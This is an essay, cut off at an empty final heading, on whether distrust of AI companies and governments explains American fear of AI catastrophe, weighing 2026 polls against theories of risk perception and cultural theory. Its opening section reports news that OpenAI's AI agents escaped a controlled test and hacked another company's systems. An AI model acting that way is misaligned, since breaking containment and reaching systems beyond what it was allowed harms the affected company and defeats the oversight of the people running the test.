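# How distrust of institutions shapes public perception of AI catastrophic risk

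## The question, the terms and what polls show

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It was long a subject for specialists, but in September 2026 several American pollsters asked the general public about it or a similar risk, and most respondents were worried. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

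The two figures may be connected, with people fearing AI because they distrust those who build it. But people might equally fear AI because it offends their values about how society should run, because they know little about it, or because they have looked at the evidence and found it frightening. The right response depends on the cause. If the cause is distrust, a company could publish a great deal of safety research and reassure hardly anyone, while an outside inspector might reassure many. If it is ignorance, explanation ought to work. If people are reacting to a real danger, reassuring them is the wrong aim.

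The September polls came after a run of alarming news. In *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, Reuters (2026) recalled that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had said its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher at the rival company Anthropic had just resigned over the possible threat to humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger had put the chance that this threat would materialize within a decade at more than 10%. In a poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for slower development and more oversight, so the public was hearing the warning partly from people it says it does not trust.

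### What two high percentages leave open

In Quinnipiac's sample, 73% feared for human survival and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% must have held both views, and at most 73% could have. If the two attitudes were unrelated, 73% of the distrustful would also have been afraid, or about 54% of the whole sample (0.73 × 0.74). A majority of Americans could therefore hold both views without any connection between them.

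At the low end of the range, with an overlap of 47, all 26 people who did not express distrust would be afraid, compared with 47 of the 74 who did, or 64%. Distrust would then go with less fear. The overlap could be even smaller for strong feelings, since only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were "very" concerned and 45% had no trust at all. Those two groups could have no members in common.

To learn more, a researcher needs each person's answers to both questions. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 100 people hold both views. Subtraction then gives the rest of the table.

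| | Afraid | Not afraid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Not distrustful | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Among the distrustful 81% are afraid, and among the others 50%. The usual summary of such a pattern is the correlation, a number that runs from −1 (the two measures move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they move in perfect step). For two yes-or-no questions it is the overlap minus the overlap that chance alone would produce, divided by a term that puts the result on the standard scale:

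(0.60 − 0.54) ÷ √(0.73 × 0.27 × 0.74 × 0.26) = 0.06 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 0.31

Variance explained is the square of that number, here a little over 9%. Variance measures how much people differ. On a yes-or-no question, it equals the share who answer yes times the share who answer no, so the variance in fear is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. Calculating the same product separately for people who distrust the leaders of AI companies and for everyone else, then averaging the two by group size, gives 0.179. Knowing whether a person distrusts those leaders therefore reduces the variance in fear by about 9%.

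Both descriptions of the table are accurate, and both cover the same hundred people. But a researcher who quotes 81% against 50% makes distrust look decisive, while one who quotes 9% makes it look minor.

"Explained" is also a statistical term and does not imply causation. A correlation of 0.31 is the same whichever attitude came first. Distrust may increase fear of AI, but someone who concludes on independent grounds that AI could kill everyone also has a strong reason to think less of the executives who sell it. A third factor, such as political outlook or a week of bad headlines, may affect both attitudes. The interview itself can also produce a correlation, since someone in a bad mood may choose the most negative answer to one question after another. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need surveys that follow the same people over time, or experiments that change one attitude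 and then measure the other.

### Misuse, loss of control and the kinds of trust

An AI catastrophe could happen through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group gets its help in making a pathogen. In loss of control, the AI system itself does the harm, because it pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody manages to stop it in time. The two fears involve different kinds of distrust. People who fear misuse worry about who might get the technology and whether companies and governments will prevent that, while people who fear loss of control doubt that the engineers understand their own product.

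Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be. It is distinct from the risk itself, which for AI nobody can calculate from past cases, so even experts can only estimate it. People can judge a danger to be unlikely but very bad. In an American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who answers 1% can also tell a pollster that they are very concerned without contradicting themselves, since everyone's life is at stake. Headline writers tend to blur the difference between thinking a catastrophe is possible and being afraid of it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which people can accept without being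 terrified.

Institutional trust is willingness to rely on an organisation, such as a company, a regulator or a government, because one thinks it competent, honest or both. Someone can think AI companies brilliant but greedy, and the government well-meaning but incompetent. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe trust as a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from answers about another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Two surveys of trust may therefore have measured different things. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks about confidence in the government to regulate AI "effectively", which is mostly a question about competence, and about confidence in companies to develop AI "responsibly", which is closer to a question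 about character. Quinnipiac asked about trust in the companies' leaders without specifying what kind, so respondents had to decide for themselves.

General trust is a person's tendency to trust people and organisations of all kinds. Someone with low general trust will distrust AI executives along with Congress, newspapers and perhaps their neighbours. If such people also worry more about dangers in general, distrust of AI companies and fear of AI will correlate even if no AI company has done anything to cause this. A survey with questions only about AI cannot rule out this explanation.

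The last term is the deficit model, the assumption that the public fears a technology because it lacks knowledge of it. If that is right, people who know more should fear less, and education should reduce fear. The evidence on AI is mixed. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Over roughly the same years, Gallup's (2026) annual survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. These trends don't settle whether knowledge reduces fear, because people can hear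 a lot about AI without understanding it. A defender of the deficit model could reply that real knowledge never rose much.

### What Americans fear, and whom they distrust

Quinnipiac asked its respondents which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse led by 52% to 33%, with 12% offering no opinion. Because respondents had to choose one, the 33% understates how many Americans worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September 2026, covered that danger by itself and reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people evidently worry about both and pick misuse when they can pick only one, so the Quinnipiac result is weaker evidence than it first appears that fear of AI is largely a fear about people and institutions.

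Most respondents in these polls favor safety requirements and slower AI development. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. When offered four views about pace, 47% said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News likewise summarized its own findings as a wish to slow development without stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. When respondents had to choose between developing AI safely and keeping the American lead over other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead.

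Human extinction is only part of what these people have in mind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said his first concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up the robots in *Terminator*. Someone like him could tell one pollster that AI is moving too fast and another that he fears for human survival, and mean rather different things each time.

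The most careful national figures on distrust come from Pew, which asked the same two questions in August 2024 and February 2026. The later survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, meaning a sample of that size will usually come within 1.6 points of the answer all American adults would have given.

| Confidence (%) | Government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | The same, 2026 | Companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | The same, 2026 |
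|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Some | 22 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| Not too much | 41 | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| None | 21 | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Not sure | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey, add the bottom two grades together: 67% had little or no confidence in the government, up from 62%, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies, exactly as before. The whole of the rise for government came in the harshest answer, "none", and the national total conceals a swap between the parties, with Democrats losing confidence as Republicans gained it. The flat line for companies is perhaps more surprising. Between the two surveys the share of adults who use chatbots went from a third to about half, and all that direct experience left distrust of the makers where it was. (Both surveys came before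 the escapes and resignations of summer 2026.)

Quinnipiac's figure for company leaders, 74%, is well above Pew's 59% for companies. The gap is wider for the most distrustful answer, with 45% having no trust at all in the leaders and 21% having no confidence at all in the companies. Seven months of bad news may explain some of the difference, and so may the wording. People can think worse of a handful of famous executives than of "U.S. companies", a phrase that covers every firm that uses AI as well as the few that build it. Gallup asked a different question, about whether businesses will use AI responsibly, and Semafor reported that only 27% of Americans trust them to do so.

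Some pollsters have come closer to the reasons for distrust by asking about companies' motives and effort. In another survey, CBS News found that large majorities saw gaining power and replacing human workers as among AI companies' top motives for encouraging people to use the technology. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Both complaints are that the companies could do better and choose not to, rather than that they are ignorant or clumsy.

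Politicians fare little better. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either party over the other, and two-thirds of respondents to CBS News's survey thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure people use AI appropriately. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many Americans, then, want rules from a government that they do not expect to regulate well. These views need not conflict, because a person can think a weak regulator is better than none, and the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll endorsed standards that the pollster described as "independent".

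Nearly all of these numbers are from the United States. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Western countries, and warn against applying findings from one region to another.

### How wording and prompting change the answers

Survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask, as Dreksler and colleagues stress. Some of the 2026 polls illustrate this well.

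Poll results also depend on whether respondents are offered a middle answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% said it would do more good than harm, little changed from March. Pew asked about AI's impact on people personally over the next 20 years and also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". With those options, 31% chose a negative answer and 23% a positive one. The questions are not identical, but much of the difference must come from people who see both sides and had to pick one when there was no middle option. A reader who saw only the Quinnipiac figures would think that most Americans had made up their minds.

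Offering a "not sure" option has a similar effect. In a poll of 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying that AI development was moving too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, which leaves nobody undecided. Pew let people say that they were not sure; 16% did, and 63% chose "too quickly". When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, "too quickly" was lower among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and "about the right pace" was lower overall. These drops occurred because at least some people gave none of the three answers, not because opinion had swung towards AI.

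Sampling error is another reason to doubt small changes in polls. Reuters reported that the share of Americans who see AI as having a negative effect on society had reached a new high of 39%, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be chance.

Poll results depend most on whether the pollster mentions AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, in their own words, three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model categorized the answers and people checked its work. After weighting the results to match the British adult population, the researchers estimated that 9% named AI. A year earlier, YouGov had asked the British public to choose up to three causes from a list, and 17% chose AI or robots.

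| Cause of extinction | Named freely, 2024 (%) | Chosen from a list, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58 | 38 |
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | 55 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 29 |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25 | 20 |
| AI | 9 | 17 |

Most people in the 2024 survey filled all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two items each, so risks should score higher in the free answers. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids did, but AI's share nearly doubles when it appears on a list. Nuclear war also scores higher on the list, but that is because many people in the 2024 survey wrote something about war in general, which Rethink Priorities counted separately. War and weapons of mass destruction together reached 75%. Open questions in other surveys produced similarly low figures for AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that used the same method, found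 that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named it.

Rethink Priorities offered two guesses about the gap between prompted and unprompted answers. Perhaps people do not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a printed list and feel that the answer is respectable. Which guess is right affects how to interpret the American polls. If people were embarrassed, the prompted figure is closer to what they believe, and the unprompted figure should have risen since, because company scientists now say such things in public. If people had not thought of the idea, the prompted figure partly measures their reaction to a suggestion.

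The gap between 9% in Britain in 2024 and 73% in the United States in 2026 should not be read as the effect of prompting, because the country, the year and the question all changed. Quinnipiac asked about AI alone, with no rival threats and no limit of three, and people can easily be "somewhat concerned" that something could potentially happen. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who see a moderate risk at about two-thirds, so the high American figures do not depend on one question's wording. In both cases, though, the pollster named the danger first.

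In February 2026, Pew asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% gave answers that Pew classified as robots and science fiction. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned AI agents, the kind of system that broke out of OpenAI's test a few months later. Most people who answer a question about AI and human survival are therefore judging machines they have never used and cannot inspect. They have to rely on something else, and one obvious candidate is their opinion of the companies and officials in charge.

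## The view that people judge a danger by who is in charge of it

People cannot examine an AI system for themselves, just as they cannot examine an airliner or a vaccine. According to one view of public fear, they instead consider what kind of organisation runs the technology, and this determines how frightened they are.

Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, illustrate this view with the decision whether to take an umbrella on a Sunday walk. In August, someone who sees blue sky leaves it at home. In April the sky is a poor guide, so the walker checks the forecast, and the decision then depends on whether the walker believes the forecaster knows more about the weather and reports it truthfully. If the forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, a walker who trusts forecasters goes out without the umbrella, while one who distrusts them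 may take it anyway.

When people cannot check a claim about a technology, such as a company's statement that its new AI model is safe to release, they look at whoever made the claim and manages the hazard. They consider whether those people know what they are doing, care about the public, and are open about what they find. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen qualities that make people trust a risk manager, and Eiser and White argue that most of them can be reduced to these three. People who judge the risk manager well on these qualities accept the assurance and worry less, while others give it little weight. People tend to think that businesses know their own products well enough but doubt their concern for the public and their honesty. Americans told CBS News roughly the same thing about AI companies.

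### Why reassurance fails when trust is low

Some arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose that a person starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An inspector then approves it, and the person believes that this inspector approves 95% of safe systems but only 10% of dangerous ones. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of danger falls to

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

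Suppose instead that the approval comes from the company itself, and the person believes the company would approve 95% of its systems whether or not they were safe. The person's estimate of the chance of danger stays at 20%. Adding a hundred pages of test results would not change it if the person cannot evaluate them and assumes the company would have published something similar either way.

In this example, distrust stops fear from falling but does not increase it. Distrust increases fear when people doubt how the company manages the risk as well as what it says about it. How dangerous an AI system is depends partly on how carefully its makers test it, secure it and choose their customers, so someone who thinks the makers are careless has reason to start from an estimate above 20%. Eiser and White apply this reasoning even to floods and earthquakes, where human decisions do the most to make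 the consequences better or worse. Judging a risk therefore partly means judging the people who make those decisions. An AI company both makes the decisions and reports on them, so a person who distrusts it has two reasons to be afraid.

Someone who cannot judge the engineering will also struggle to judge how good the engineers are at their jobs, but will find it easier to form an opinion about what they want. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), a paper on the risks of electromagnetic fields, separates trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on past performance. In this model trust also affects confidence, according to a summary in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*. People who think that an organisation shares their values will judge its record more favourably. The companies building advanced AI have a record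 of only a few years, so on this account the public's opinion of them should depend heavily on what people think their aims are.

### Freudenburg's defence of relying on trust

The American sociologist William Freudenburg disagreed that people are being lazy when they judge a danger by who is in charge of it. In *Risk and Recreancy* (1993), he complained that most research on risk perception had studied the people who perceive risks, and argued that the institutions responsible for managing those risks deserved more attention.

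Freudenburg (2001), in *Risk, responsibility and recreancy*, notes that the statistical risk of death has dropped a great deal over the past century, yet public concern about risk has grown. He suggests that specialisation may explain both. Specialisation brought many advances, but it also left everyone dependent on strangers whose work they cannot check. That dependence creates room for what Freudenburg calls recreancy, the failure of institutions to carry out their duties with enough vigour to merit the trust that society gives them. An institution can be recreant without lying, as when an inspectorate has the staff to visit a factory every month but goes once a year.

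If the remaining danger in modern life comes largely from specialists who fail at their jobs, it makes sense to ask about the specialists. A nervous airline passenger would learn more from finding out whether the airline skimps on maintenance than from taking a course in aerodynamics. Similarly, a member of the public can't realistically check an AI company's safety claim but may notice that the company broke an earlier promise.

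Freudenburg's argument depends on people being reasonably good at telling which institutions deserve trust. It is sensible to ask whether a regulator can be trusted, but someone who distrusts it only because the other party appointed its head is judging it badly.

### Does trust matter more when people know less?

If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, trust should matter most when they know little about a hazard. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this by asking 91 American students to rate 25 technologies and activities on their risk to American society, their benefit, how much the students knew about them, and how much confidence the students had in the authorities regulating them. For hazards the students knew little about, more trust was associated with much lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, trust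 had no significant correlation with either.

Other researchers had found that people who think a technology is risky usually think it has few benefits, although many things, such as surgery, are both risky and useful. Siegrist and Cvetkovich offered trust as an explanation, since the link between perceived risk and benefit weakened once they controlled for it. Students who trusted the authorities apparently used that opinion to answer both questions.

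For two decades this was a leading explanation of why trust and fear go together, and its appeal for AI is easy to see. But 91 students is a small sample. Well-known and little-known hazards also differ in more than familiarity. People largely manage many well-known hazards, such as cycling and drinking, for themselves, so trust in the authorities might matter less there even to someone who knew nothing about those hazards.

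Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people, mostly Dutch and German students and American online workers, and 33 hazards, including all of the original 25. Trust again went with lower perceived risk. The difference that knowledge made was the reverse of the original finding:

| How much people felt they knew | Change in perceived risk for a one-unit rise in trust |
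|---|---|
| Little | −0.15 |
| An average amount | −0.16 |
| A lot | −0.18 |

Both scales are in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely answers spread. The differences are tiny, but the new sample was more than ten times as large, and the reversal remained when the researchers used the original 25 hazards and method. Pauer and colleagues think that the 2000 result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that the internet has since changed how people use what they know. Asteroid impacts did follow the original pattern, which is interesting because an asteroid strike, like an AI catastrophe, is a disaster that nobody has lived through. But with 33 hazards, a few should fit by chance. AI was not among them.

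The replication also found a link between trust and perceived risk, but it did not support the best-known explanation for that link. Both studies measured knowledge by how much people felt they knew, so neither shows whether the results hold for people who are actually well informed. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that Americans will rely less on their opinion of AI companies as they come to feel more familiar with AI.

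Pauer and colleagues suggest that people rely on trust because they lack control. In an analysis they had not planned in detail, trust had a slightly stronger effect among people who felt they had less personal control over a hazard than they wanted (−0.13), compared with those who felt they had more (−0.10). This would fit Freudenburg's argument well. A computer scientist at a university knows far more about AI than a truck driver does, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. However, the difference appeared only for hazards that people often encounter. For those they rarely encounter, trust mattered equally at high and low levels of control.

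### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 the American psychologist Paul Slovic proposed that trust is slow to build and can be lost in an instant. Slovic and his colleagues gave participants 45 statements about how managers ran a nuclear power plant, some good news (the plant keeps good records) and some bad (its records are poor). Participants said how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Eiser and White later reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most, while giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised it the most.

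Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is hard to see. When a nuclear plant runs safely for a day, there is no event to report, and the same is true when nothing escapes from an AI laboratory.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, criticized Slovic's evidence as a record of students' folk psychology about trust, which naturally agreed with common sense. The participants were predicting how they would react to hypothetical events, and may have been repeating the familiar idea that trust is easily lost.

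Other researchers asked whether the asymmetry came from the choice of nuclear power, which many people already disliked. People accept news more readily when it fits what they already think, so they more readily believe bad news about an industry they dislike. White and Eiser wrote descriptions of 12 events, half good and half bad, and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for nuclear power, but a smaller effect for pharmaceuticals. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) likewise found that the effect of news depended on how much people already trusted an industry.

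This does not entirely refute Slovic's idea. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that those with firm opinions, for or against, interpreted events to fit those opinions. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good. The two explanations currently have much the same implications for AI companies. Most Americans already distrust these companies and will discount their good news, and the undecided will give more weight to the bad.

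The kind of news also matters. In Slovic's data, a good policy, such as careful selection and training of staff, raised trust by an average of 3.64 points, compared with 2.50 for a single good event. White and Eiser also compared different kinds of mistake at a nuclear plant. When managers shut the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that proved faulty, trust in them rose more than when they openly dealt with a real danger. Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and hid their mistake, and much less when they admitted it. These were again reactions to imaginary events, each presented once, and Eiser and White expect that people would lose patience with repeated false alarms.

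### Woods's argument about AI

Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, applied this view to AI in a 2026 column in The Manila Times. Woods argues that most people do not understand how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work and cannot assess claims about their safety, so their attitudes depend on how much they trust the institutions that develop, sell and regulate the technology. Woods cites genetically modified food and vaccines as earlier cases in which public confidence fell without new scientific evidence to justify it.

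Woods also notes that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are far more excited about AI than Americans are. In each of those countries, at least half of respondents to the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, said they trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison fits the theory, but it covers only a few countries, and they differ in many other ways. Rapid economic growth, for example, could make people both pleased with their government and hopeful about technology.

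Woods concludes that technology companies benefit from a government that the public trusts, and that some of them have been damaging it. Woods's example is Direct File, a free online tax-filing service that the Department of Government Efficiency dismantled. Elon Musk, who used to run that department, is now among those asking Americans to embrace AI. Woods would rather companies helped governments design rules that work.

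Woods writes that public trust in a technology depends partly on whether people believe it is safe. If trust in AI already includes a belief that AI is safe, it cannot also explain that belief, so the argument has to rely on trust in institutions, measured separately. The fears that Woods lists are lost jobs, surveillance, crime and benefits that go to the powerful, which are mostly things that people would do with AI or allow others to do. The argument needs a further step to show that distrust of institutions also explains the fear of an AI system that escapes everyone's control.

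### What the view predicts

If people judge AI by who is in charge of it, those who distrust AI companies and regulators should fear it more than people in the same country who trust them. Fear should also be higher in countries where trust is lower, and it should rise in years when trust falls. Woods cites Pew figures in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, but gives no evidence that trust fell by a similar amount. Distrust of AI companies stayed level in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, so the view can explain any increase in fear over that period only by the decline in confidence in government.

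If this view is right, news about who is in charge of AI should have a large effect on how dangerous people think it is, while new technical information should have little effect unless it comes from somebody they trust. For example, if Congress gave a respected independent inspector the power to block the release of a model, people should become less afraid even though the models had not changed. The deficit model predicts roughly the opposite, because appointing an inspector doesn't teach people how AI works.

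Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported an early result that went against this view in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in various organisations to handle AI did not predict support for developing it.

### Sjöberg's objection and Siegrist's reply

The most persistent critic of this research is Lennart Sjöberg, of the Stockholm School of Economics. He points out that most studies find only a modest correlation between trust and perceived risk, with trust typically explaining about 10% of the variance. He adds that such results are statistically significant mainly because the surveys are large. In Pauer and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's average trust and their average perceived risk was −0.22, which means trust explained about 5% of the variance.

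Michael Siegrist, the Swiss psychologist behind the 2000 study, had found a much stronger relationship in 1999. Sjöberg attributes this to Siegrist's questionnaire, which measured both trust and risk by asking people how far they agreed with a series of statements. Most researchers asked for separate ratings of each. People tend to answer similar questions in similar ways, and Sjöberg reports that one of his own studies confirmed this explanation.

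Defenders of trust as an explanation can reply that 10% of the variance is more than it sounds. In the earlier invented table of 100 people, a similar share went with a wide gap in fear between the distrustful and everyone else. Survey answers are also noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the shares of the variation in each set of answers that reflect real differences between people. If the true correlation were −0.5 and both shares were 0.6, a survey would tend to find −0.3. Trust would then appear to explain 9% of the variance when it actually explained 25%.

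Variance explained also measures only differences between people. If every American distrusted AI companies, distrust would explain none of the variation in American fear, even if it had caused all of that fear. Distrust is widespread, so a survey within the United States could understate its importance. This makes the theory harder to test, because the evidence must come from other countries, other years or experiments.

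Sjöberg cites a study in four Western European countries by his colleague Viklund, which found that general trust predicted perceived risk better than trust in those who manage the particular hazard. If people judged a danger by who was in charge of it, trust in those managers should have been the better predictor.

Sjöberg also thinks that researchers have been studying the wrong kind of distrust. After two small Swedish communities voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site, interviews showed that some residents did not want the waste even though they did not really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities. Sjöberg explains that people can think scientists are honest and competent and still believe that science does not have all the answers. He reports that this belief matters more to perceived risk than distrust of experts or organisations does. His explanation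 would fit the fear of losing control of AI particularly well, since people can trust engineers' intentions and still fear that they have built something they do not fully understand. But his own criticism of Siegrist may apply here too, because saying that a technology has unknown effects is already close to saying that it is risky, so answers to the two questions would almost inevitably be correlated.

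Two decades after his study with Cvetkovich, Siegrist returned to the dispute in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021). He concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, so a typical figure such as Sjöberg's 10% may be a poor guide to any one technology, AI included. He also accepts that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which reveal little about causes, and calls for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. With AI, a researcher could tell a random half of a sample that independent inspectors now oversee a laboratory and measure whether their fear falls. In a second sample, the researcher could describe a newly discovered danger in the technology itself and measure whether trust in the laboratory falls.

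## The view that worldview decides which dangers people fear

Distrust of institutions and fear of a technology might also go together because both come from an earlier conviction about how society should be run. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Risk and Culture* (1982), the founding work of the cultural theory of risk. In their account, people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred social order and blame the institutions that violate it. Someone who thinks large companies have too much power already distrusts AI companies and is ready to believe that their products are dangerous before hearing any evidence.

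Douglas came to the subject from the study of taboos. One of her examples is Deuteronomy, where God threatens Israelites who break the commandments with fever, blight and mildew. A community that believes this will watch for sinners, so the fear helps to uphold the rules. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan suggests that a Manhattan community with a similar social structure today might blame floods and fires on industry and excessive consumption rather than on sin. The theory is about which of many real dangers a community picks out and whom it holds responsible.

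### Grid, group and the four worldviews

Douglas described social life with two measures. Group is how much people depend on a community with clear boundaries. Grid is how far rank, sex, age or office dictates what each person may do. A monastery is high on both and a street market is low on both. Each combination of high and low produces a worldview. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) set out the theory's predictions for each worldview in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*.

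| Worldview | Group | Grid | Expected to trust | Expected to see as the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Government, doctors, scientists | Crime and disorder |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Trade unions, environmental groups | Large companies, secretive authorities |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Companies | Regulation and other limits on free bargaining |
| Fatalist | Low | High | No firm expectation | Bad luck, and decisions made by others |

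People interpret a warning about nuclear power according to their worldview. Egalitarians readily believe it because they already regard the industry as unjust and unaccountable. Individualists suspect that it will lead to restrictions on business. Hierarchists hear it as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent, and fatalists doubt that anyone will ask their opinion.

Later cultural theorists also linked each worldview to a belief about nature. Individualists think nature recovers from whatever people do to it, while egalitarians think the slightest interference could cause a disaster. Hierarchists think nature recovers only up to a limit, which experts have to find and governments have to enforce. Fatalists think nature is unpredictable.

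### What each worldview implies about AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote four decades before ChatGPT, so applying their theory to AI takes some guesswork. The pictures of nature are a good place to start, because people who argue about AI catastrophe often disagree about whether mistakes can be repaired. An individualist would expect companies to release a system, find its faults and fix them, while an egalitarian would worry that a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm.

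On this view, egalitarians are likely to take AI catastrophe seriously and blame corporate power for it, because they would see a few rich firms imposing a risk on everyone without asking. They would object to that power even if AI worked perfectly. State control might not satisfy them either, because they prefer decisions in which the public takes part, and a secret military AI programme violates equality as much as a private one does.

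On this view, individualists should be sceptical about catastrophe, because those who warn of it usually want licences, delays or bans. They would mind corporate power less, unless a company used regulation to keep out its competitors. State control should alarm them, such as a government using AI to watch its citizens. An individualist could therefore be very afraid of AI while opposing most of the laws that other people who fear it want.

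How hierarchists react to a warning depends a lot on who gives it. They are usually calm about technologies that experts have approved, and they would accept powerful companies under proper supervision. Misuse by criminals and terrorists should worry them more than the technology itself. But some of the experts in charge of AI now predict disaster, so a hierarchist who defers to them should be frightened.

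Fatalists might tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI and still support no policy, because they expect to have no influence on what happens.

If cultural theory is right, the respected independent inspector imagined earlier would not calm everyone. Hierarchists would probably feel safer. Individualists would see another official with the power to stop a business, and egalitarians would ask who had chosen the inspector. If people judge a danger by who is in charge of it, a trustworthy institution should reassure people generally, but cultural theory implies that they disagree about what makes an institution trustworthy.

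The theory's predictions are vaguest for loss of control, because people of any worldview can find someone to blame when an AI system escapes, such as greedy companies, weak regulators or a state that wanted the technology for its army. The theory could therefore explain almost any poll after the fact. To test it, researchers need to measure worldviews reliably and state their predictions in advance.

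### From theory to questionnaire

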